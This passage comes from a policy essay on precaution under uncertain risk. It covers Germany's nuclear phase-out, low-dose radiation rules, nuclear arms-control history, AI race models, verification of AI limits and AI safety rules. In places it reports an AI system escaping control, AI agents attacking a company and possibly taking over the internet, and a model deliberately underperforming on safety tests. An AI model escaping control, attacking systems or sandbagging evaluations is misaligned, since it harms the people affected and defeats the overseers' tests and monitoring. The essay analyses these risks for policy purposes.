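Jarvis and colleagues concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation shows why. The world's three major accidents work out at about one in 6,700 reactor-years. At that rate, closing ten reactors prevents 0.0015 accidents a year. Suppose an accident costs €200 billion, somewhat more than the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima:

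10 × (1/6,700) × €200 billion ≈ €0.3 billion a year

That is a tenth of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost. For the phase-out to break even, an accident would have to cost about €2 trillion. An accident near a large German city could be far more expensive than Fukushima, where much of the fallout landed in the ocean, and a few estimates run into the trillions. People who take those estimates seriously can still defend the closures.

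The number of deaths caused by closing reactors depends heavily on what replaces them. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, estimates that the phase-out caused 19,200 premature deaths between 2011 and 2023. It assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the 800 terawatt-hours (TWh) of lost nuclear electricity. The table applies death rates from Our World in Data, which include both accidents and air pollution, to the same 800 TWh.

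| Replacement | Deaths per TWh | Deaths for 800 TWh |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 | 19,700 |
| Gas | 2.8 | 2,200 |
| Wind | 0.04 | 32 |

The death rate for nuclear power is 0.03, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, so reactors would have caused about 24 deaths. The rates for coal and gas come from a 2007 study of European power stations and probably overstate the pollution from plants with modern filters. Even so, the estimated number of deaths varies by a factor of hundreds depending on the substitute.

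German renewable output grew by more than nuclear output fell, so defenders of the phase-out say that renewables replaced the reactors. But if Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms anyway, it could have kept the reactors and closed coal plants instead. This argument for the phase-out holds only if the phase-out caused some of that building. That is plausible, because the coalition that introduced the solar subsidies in 2000 also negotiated the first nuclear phase-out that year, and some of its supporters opposed nuclear power. Nobody has a good estimate of how much renewable capacity Germany would have built without the promise to close the reactors.

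### Why low doses are hard to study

The projection of 130 radiation deaths, like most radiation rules, rests on a model called linear no-threshold. AIP, the American Institute of Physics, explains that under this model no dose is completely safe and the added risk of cancer is directly proportional to the dose. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 2006 that a dose of 100 millisieverts gives a person about a 1 percent chance of developing cancer. The model then implies:

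added risk = 0.0001 × dose in millisieverts

American rules limit the dose from a nuclear facility to 1 millisievert a year for members of the public and 50 for workers. A single year at the limit adds a cancer risk of one in 10,000 for a member of the public and one in 200 for a worker. If a million people each received 1 millisievert, the model would predict 100 added cancers, but there would be none if doses below 100 millisieverts were harmless.

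About 40 percent of Americans develop cancer at some point, so a small increase is very hard to detect. If researchers compare two equally large groups that differ only in radiation dose, they need about 3.8/*r*² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an added risk *r* at the usual standard of statistical significance.

| Dose (millisieverts) | Added risk of cancer | People needed in each group |
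|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 38,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 3.8 million |
| 1 | 0.01% | 380 million |

No study can therefore test the model directly at the public limit. Researchers have to extrapolate from higher doses and from what they know about cells.

The best evidence for the model at fairly low doses comes from a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, which David Richardson and colleagues updated in 2023. Deaths from solid cancers rose by about 5 percent for each 100 milligrays of radiation absorbed, and the increase per unit of dose was no smaller among workers with low doses. The researchers had little information on smoking, but the increase remained when they excluded lung cancer.

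In *Annual radiation limits are biological nonsense and murderously inefficient*, Devanney argues fiercely against the model. He says that cells constantly repair DNA because normal metabolism damages it far more than background radiation does, so a dose received slowly should do less harm than the same dose received at once. He also cites the long-running study of atomic bomb survivors, in which cancer risk rises more steeply at higher doses, so a straight line would exaggerate the danger of small ones. In Karunagappally, an Indian area with high natural radiation, researchers have found no conclusive evidence of extra cancers.

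These points suggest that the model may overstate the risk of low doses received slowly, but they do not show that any dose is safe, because a curve can bend upwards and still show some risk at every dose. The bomb survivors received their radiation all at once, so their data also provide little evidence about slow exposure. If the model does overstate the risk, Fukushima's radiation toll was smaller than 130 and the evacuation is even harder to justify.

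### As low as reasonably achievable

For about 50 years, American regulators have required nuclear plants to keep radiation doses within limits and to reduce them further where they reasonably can, a duty known as "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). This duty makes sense if every dose carries some risk, because a cheap reduction below the limit would still prevent cancers.

In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), the radiation health physicist Emily Caffrey calls ALARA, the rule that radiation exposure be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", a fair idea. But she says it forced companies into ever stricter measures because people disagree about what is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that without ALARA companies would lose an incentive to maintain the practices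 that protected workers and the public.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already had a way to make "reasonable" more precise. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis values each person-rem avoided at $5,200. A person-rem is one rem, or 10 millisieverts, received by one person. Suppose a plant could spend $1 million on shielding that spares 100 workers a tenth of a rem each. The shielding would avoid 10 person-rem at $100,000 each, about 19 times the guideline, so it would be unreasonable. If the plant could achieve the same reduction for $20,000, or $2,000 per person-rem, it should do so.

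It is hard to say how much ALARA itself has added to the price of nuclear power. American construction costs rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s, when regulators were adding safety requirements, but poor project management and design changes during construction also contributed. The accidents justified many of the new rules. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months and caused thousands of thyroid cancers, mostly in people exposed as children. Strict rules may also explain why American plants have such a good safety record, in which case the record is poor evidence that the rules are unnecessary.

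### What American regulators have changed

On 23 May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. The order told the agency to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider fixed limits instead (Mondaq, *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework*, 2026). The Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA (McDermott, Associated Press, 2026).

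In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep the linear model. It found too little scientific evidence for a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. The main annual dose limits for workers and the public would stay the same. Plants would take stricter measures as workers' doses approached the limits, and some workers could receive higher doses in special circumstances. The proposal would also raise the dose limits for the radioactive liquids and gases that plants release, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026). Existing plants could keep their current programmes. The rule could take effect early in 2027.

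The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers who already have a 55 mph speed limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He said the ambiguity makes it hard to design new, smaller reactors, which the United States needs because data centres and industry are using more electricity. The ambiguity is a real problem, but dropping ALARA is hard to reconcile with keeping the linear model. Under that model, a worker who receives 4 rem in a year faces 40 times the added risk of one who receives 0.1 rem, although both are within the limit. A fixed price per person-rem would give designers a clear rule and still require cheap reductions in dose.

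The agency has also changed how it reviews reactors:

- In October 2026 it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from Energy Department and military reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents feared weaker civilian oversight, while the NRC said it would still review each application independently.
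- In November it published a rule with strict deadlines for contested licensing hearings, which National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls the biggest change to its procedures since 2004.
- Later that month it narrowed the work of its independent safety committee. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer routinely examine licence renewals or review the agency's safety research. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

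Faster reviews could save lives if new reactors replace coal or gas plants, but would save fewer if the reactors only meet additional demand. The changes to oversight carry a separate risk, because independent reviewers can catch errors that a company and its regulator have both missed, and the NRC is losing experienced staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and that interns and fellows would replace them.

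### Precautions that ignore the substitute

Closing a reactor removes a small chance of a very large accident. If coal replaces it, people nearby breathe more polluted air every day, and some of them will die even if the coal plant runs normally. Estimates of the number of deaths differ across the German studies, but all of them show that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost nuclear power. Germany could have avoided much of this harm by closing coal plants before reactors. It shut its last reactors in 2023, but the law allows coal plants to run until 2038.

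The harm is harder to see when strict rules stop companies from building reactors at all, because nobody can measure the output of a plant that was never built. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, assuming that fossil fuels, mainly coal, would have replaced it. The same reasoning implies that cancelling a reactor caused deaths if coal replaced it, but very few if wind power did.

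Some precautions make reactors safer without requiring another energy source to replace them. The Onagawa plant was closer to the 2011 earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi, but its builders had put it almost 15 metres above the sea, and it shut down safely. It then stayed closed until one of its reactors restarted in 2024, and in the meantime Japan burned more imported fossil fuel.

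## Whether rivals can hold back together: the nuclear arms record

A country that closes its reactors removes the risk of an accident there, whatever its neighbours do. But in a race for a dangerous weapon or technology, a country that stops alone may only change who finishes first, so whether it should stop depends on how its rivals would respond.

### When rivals race and when they stop

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Pausing means slowing down enough to make the system safe, so one of the two still wins eventually. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. If a state that raced wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of escaping control, in which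 case both states lose *C*.

The table gives the model's payoffs for two equally capable states when *W* is 1 and both are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If one state races while the other pauses, the racing state's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if *C* = 1 | Payoff if *C* = 5 | Payoff if *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
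| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. When *C* is 5, each state does best by copying its rival, so both would pause if each could see the other pausing. When *C* is 10, each pauses even if the other races. The first pattern gives way to the second when *C* is about 1.6, and the second to the third when *C* is about 8.9.

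When rivals are unequal, one may pause while the other races. Suppose *C* is 2 and the leader would win 90 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader then does best by pausing, but the laggard races because racing raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 percent.

Roussel and colleagues found that pausing becomes more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller or when states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. The model assumes a single, final choice, and the 15 percent risk is the researchers' interpretation of several surveys. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

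*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which the cost of a disaster has no effect on the decision to race. The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a surprise attack costs *I* to launch and destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability π. If it fails, the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. The attack is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds:

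[*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π

With π at one half and *I* at 1, increasing *D* from 10 to 100 raises the prize required for an attack from 12 to 102. More destructive weapons therefore make an attack less attractive. In the AI race, waiting doesn't protect a state in this way, because the state still suffers if its rival loses control.

The two models differ on whether one state's pause makes a catastrophe less likely. Even in the more favorable model, pausing while an equal rival races cuts the risk only from 15 to 12 percent. Almost all the benefit depends on the rival pausing too.

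Some strategists want states to supply the missing deterrent by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure behind any bid for superintelligence. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes this proposal, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would have to notice such a bid in time, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

### The plans of 1946

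In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials expected others to build them. That March a committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, released a plan for controlling atomic energy. A panel led by David Lilienthal had written it, and Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential scientist. The panel doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear plants, because a government could divert material from a legal plant. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. A government would then break the rules simply by running such a plant, and other countries would have some warning before it produced a bomb.

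Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a modified version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could veto them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. The UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but without Soviet consent the plan was never carried out. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

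According to Hatz, historians attribute the failure to growing Cold War hostility, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. One study in the review, by Boudreaux and co-authors, concludes that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to build more. Each side wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. A fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb.

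### Limits on what each side could see

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the next month it set off the largest bomb in history. The negotiations had stalled over underground tests, because seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

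In June 1963 President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Eight weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that the treaty banned only what could be seen, since it left out underground tests. The public also wanted the ban, because researchers had found that children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from the tests.

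The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China did not sign it, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to slow the arms race. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, about three-quarters of them underground.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had a similar result. Satellites could count missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile. In 1972 the superpowers capped the launchers but not the warheads, and both sides added more warheads.

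### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the forecasts

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more countries. The five states that had already tested them could keep theirs but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members agreed not to acquire any in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these members comply by measuring stocks of nuclear material, sealing containers and installing cameras.

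Inspectors mainly checked what governments declared, so Iraq could run a secret weapons programme that they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. A 1997 protocol gives them wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

In March 1963 Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. There were four then and there are nine now. Kennedy was warning of a possibility, so the difference between his figures and today's total does not measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American promises to defend West Germany and Japan also reduced the demand for bombs, as did pressure on South Korea and Taiwan. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. The treaty probably helped too, since it gave each country reason to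 believe that its neighbours were not building bombs.

It required much less of the superpowers. Boudreaux and co-authors argue that it became possible only once the two were vulnerable to each other and both gained by keeping the bomb from everyone else.

### Near misses in 1962 and 1983

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its crew had lost contact with Moscow and did not know whether war had begun. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, the captain ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him. Other veterans dispute how close the captain came to firing it.

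On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. The system had misidentified sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

Between these incidents the superpowers set up a hotline, ended their atmospheric tests and agreed rules for encounters between their navies. These steps made a repeat of the B-59 incident less likely. But the two countries had about twice as many warheads in 1983 as in 1962, and both kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, so a faulty sensor could still have led to war.

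### The end of New START

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors made 18 visits a year to check the data before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. President Vladimir Putin halted access in 2023.

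New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its main limits informally for a year, but the United States had not formally replied by then. Russia's foreign minister said his country would observe the limits as long as the United States did (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump has since turned down Putin's offer, and talks on a successor have not begun, according to Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*. Both countries lost the treaty's monitoring as well as its limits (Woolf 2026, *Four options for arms control after New START*).

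The United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches and run crisis centres around the clock. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* describes how the United States used its centre on 11 September 2001 to reassure Russian leaders that its heightened defences were not aimed at them.

Trump wants China to join a new treaty. China has about 600 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one, so a freeze would keep its arsenal far smaller than theirs. Portal Obronny adds that China relies on secrecy to protect its smaller force, because an enemy could use inspection data to choose targets. China might more easily accept a limit that left it room to grow. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a voluntary cap at New START's 700 missiles and bombers, which China would be unlikely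 to reach even if it loaded every launcher it has.

### What made restraint possible

Several conditions helped the nuclear agreements succeed:

- **Scarce material.** A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which countries can make only in specialised plants.
- **Detectable tests.** Aircraft could collect the debris of an atmospheric explosion thousands of kilometres away.
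- **Few suppliers.** After India tested a bomb in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear equipment agreed on common rules for selling it.
- **A recognised harm.** After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no government doubted what the weapons could do.

These conditions were not enough on their own. Governments knew in 1946 that the material was scarce and the bomb was terrible, but the rivals were unequal and neither trusted the other enough to go first.

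### Amodei's proposal to pace AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for collective restraint in AI in September 2026. In May his company had published *2028* (Anthropic, 2026), which argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he also wanted slower progress, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the internet.

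Amodei does not want to halt development. He thinks an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic has committed to this whatever its competitors do.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping to remove legal obstacles.
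3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to a column by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express. One level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT. Sinha objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, the way satellites can count missiles. A data centre training a new model looks much like one answering questions.

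The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the essay, Common Dreams reports, but Trump dismissed calls to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and wants tighter controls on chip exports. NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"* reports that China's state-backed Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook". The Soviet Union had made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan.

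Sinha argues that in Roussel's model a laggard stops racing when it comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. He is right, and chip controls may even make the laggard less willing to stop. Two equally matched states will each join a pause once *C* reaches 1.6. If controls raise the leader's chance of winning to 90 percent, the laggard will not join until *C* reaches 3.7. But controls also make the laggard less likely to win, which lowers the risk if it races while the leader pauses. In that case, raising the leader's chance of winning from 90 to 99 percent cuts the risk of catastrophe from about 5 percent to less than 1 percent. That result assumes the race ends when one side wins, but in reality the loser could still build a dangerous system later.

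### What the United States and China wrote down

The US and Chinese governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November their presidents publicly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, as Bill Bishop recalls in *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in September 2026. The United States then announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that guardrails for AI were good (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military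 decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026).

Trump, Xi and Putin approved a joint declaration on 19 November. The text, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points and does not mention AI. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but sets no date, limit or means of verification. The September and November exchanges may help in a crisis, but they set no limit on either country's AI that the other could check.

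### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Most proposals for verifying such limits start with chips, the closest equivalent to uranium. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the best ones and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify how countries regulate advanced AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips, so access to chips would be the reward for joining, as access to peaceful nuclear technology was under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

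Verification would then have three stages. Inspectors would count chips as they leave the factory, record which data centres receive them, and check what the chips are doing. The last stage is the hardest. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. A company would show inspectors its training records, and the inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to see whether the results matched the snapshots.

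Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If they examine a random 1 percent, and a company has used 500 chips for forbidden training, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

This works only for chips that inspectors know about. A secret data centre is the equivalent of Iraq's undeclared programme, although a large one would be hard to hide because of the electricity and cooling it needs. China is also building its own chip industry, and better training methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability. Once someone has trained a model, a thief can copy it without any scarce material.

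Parts of this system do not exist yet. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, who advises the US government on AI, says current technology could not confirm that China had stopped. He also considers a treaty unrealistic because the Senate would have to ratify it. The Senate is a smaller obstacle than he suggests, since the 1972 limit on missile launchers was an executive agreement that Congress approved by ordinary majorities. Harris expects the leaders to negotiate only after an AI disaster has killed people, and they would then need a way to verify compliance immediately.

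That is a good reason to develop one now. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. IFP notes that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Preparing these measures makes a limit possible later without committing either country to one.

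### Whether restraint hands the lead to the less careful

Critics say a country that slows down will fall behind one that takes fewer precautions. Roussel and colleagues cite a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced more than $53 billion of investment toward superintelligence.

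Supporters of restraint reply that most of them want a mutual agreement, and that winning is worth little if the winner cannot control what it has built. This reply is strongest when the leader is far ahead. In the model, a leader with a 90 percent chance of winning gains by pausing alone once *C* reaches about 1, but if the rivals are equal, *C* has to reach 8.9. A government that thinks it leads by only a few months therefore has good reason to want proof that its rival has stopped.

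Staying in front also has a drawback. Anthropic has argued that it can push others towards safer practices by competing at the frontier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competing there also encourages others to race towards superintelligence.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that if the United States does want a mutual agreement, it will have to offer China something better than permanent second place. They suggest that it also be ready to threaten trade restrictions. A threat might persuade China to negotiate, but China would still need a way to check that the United States was keeping its side of the deal.

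Kennedy's pledge in 1963 shows that one country can go first safely if its restraint is conditional and it can see whether others are matching it. In 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, and three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. But the treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The United States lost little by stopping, because its military considered the weapons of limited use. A government that stopped developing advanced AI on the same terms would give up much more.

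## How AI rules treat risks that are not yet proven

Without a deal between the United States and China, the current AI rules come from individual governments and AI companies. Most of these rules require developers to look for dangers and disclose what they find, but hardly any require them to prove that a model is safe before building or releasing it.

### Who must show what, and when

A drug company must convince a regulator that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it. None of the rules in the table formally puts that burden on the developers of the most capable AI models.

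| Rules | Who must show what | To whom | Before which step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk": tests, risk assessments, safeguards, security and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | From before a model goes on the EU market, but without prior approval | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
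| California SB 53 | Large developers: a safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risks from internal use, and critical incidents | The public, and the state's emergency office for internal risks and incidents | Model report by the day of release; incidents usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026; the governor has asked for amendments |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers: a safety framework and critical incidents | The public and a state office | No approval before release; incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
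| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers: duties similar to California's, plus a yearly audit | The public, the state and an independent auditor | No approval before release | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| US voluntary framework | Developers that take part: access to the model itself | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Final since August 2026, but unpublished |

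The EU has the strongest formal powers. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

California relies on disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), developers must publish how they manage risk, explain how they define and assess catastrophic risk, and report certain incidents. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

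New York also retreated from a stricter bill. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the law that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's, and they dropped the prohibition. Registration has now opened, and a first violation can cost a company $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers.

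The EU and California decide which AI models to regulate partly by how much computation was used to train them. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's law covers models above 10^26, with most duties reserved for companies that earn more than $500 million a year. Officials can apply such a rule before anyone has evidence that a particular model is dangerous. The drawback is that better methods keep making smaller models more capable. California's legislators acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation (reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

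The federal framework uses capability instead. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered". The order says it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 American specialists in early 2025 and found that they expected little from stricter laws. They thought voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were the most promising measures, and mandatory audits were among the least promising. Illinois made audits compulsory the following year, so they were politically feasible in at least one state.

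### Company frameworks as conditional promises

Company safety frameworks go further than these laws in one respect, by stating what would make a company stop. In each framework, the company promises to have a particular safeguard in place before continuing if its AI reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas and sets two thresholds in each.

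| Area | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
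| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer | Does research better than people, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 speed |

A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

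Before OpenAI tracks a capability, it requires a plausible causal route to severe harm, but not a probability of that harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This requirement resembles Hopster's minimum standard of evidence for a realistic threat. The danger must also be new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability, which leaves a gap. A model's ability to underperform deliberately on safety tests could make every other measurement unreliable, but OpenAI studies it without setting a threshold because it is hard to measure.

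As an exception to these promises, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that Anthropic has made a similar allowance. He also objects that each company plans alone, so companies and governments would first discuss their responses during a crisis. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and agencies would file in advance what they would do in specified emergencies.

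SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But developers write those frameworks themselves and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons.

### How OpenAI applied its "critical" threshold

OpenAI reached one of its own triggers in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August, it announced that preliminary tests could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, began monitoring everything the model did as an agent and promised to let government agencies test it.

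Astra had not yet met the threshold, so the framework required OpenAI to start preparing safeguards rather than halt development. The company went somewhat further. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run was on hold and much other work on Astra was still paused, while smaller-scale training continued. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitored.

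OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI therefore acted on a serious possibility before it had proof, and accepted delay and expense. But it also decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold, what standard the safeguards had to meet and whether they met it. An internal group advises on these decisions, the company's leaders make them and a board committee oversees them. The halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies a standard, so the company can end it by writing one. Under an adaptive speed limit, a regulator would instead decide when work could resume.

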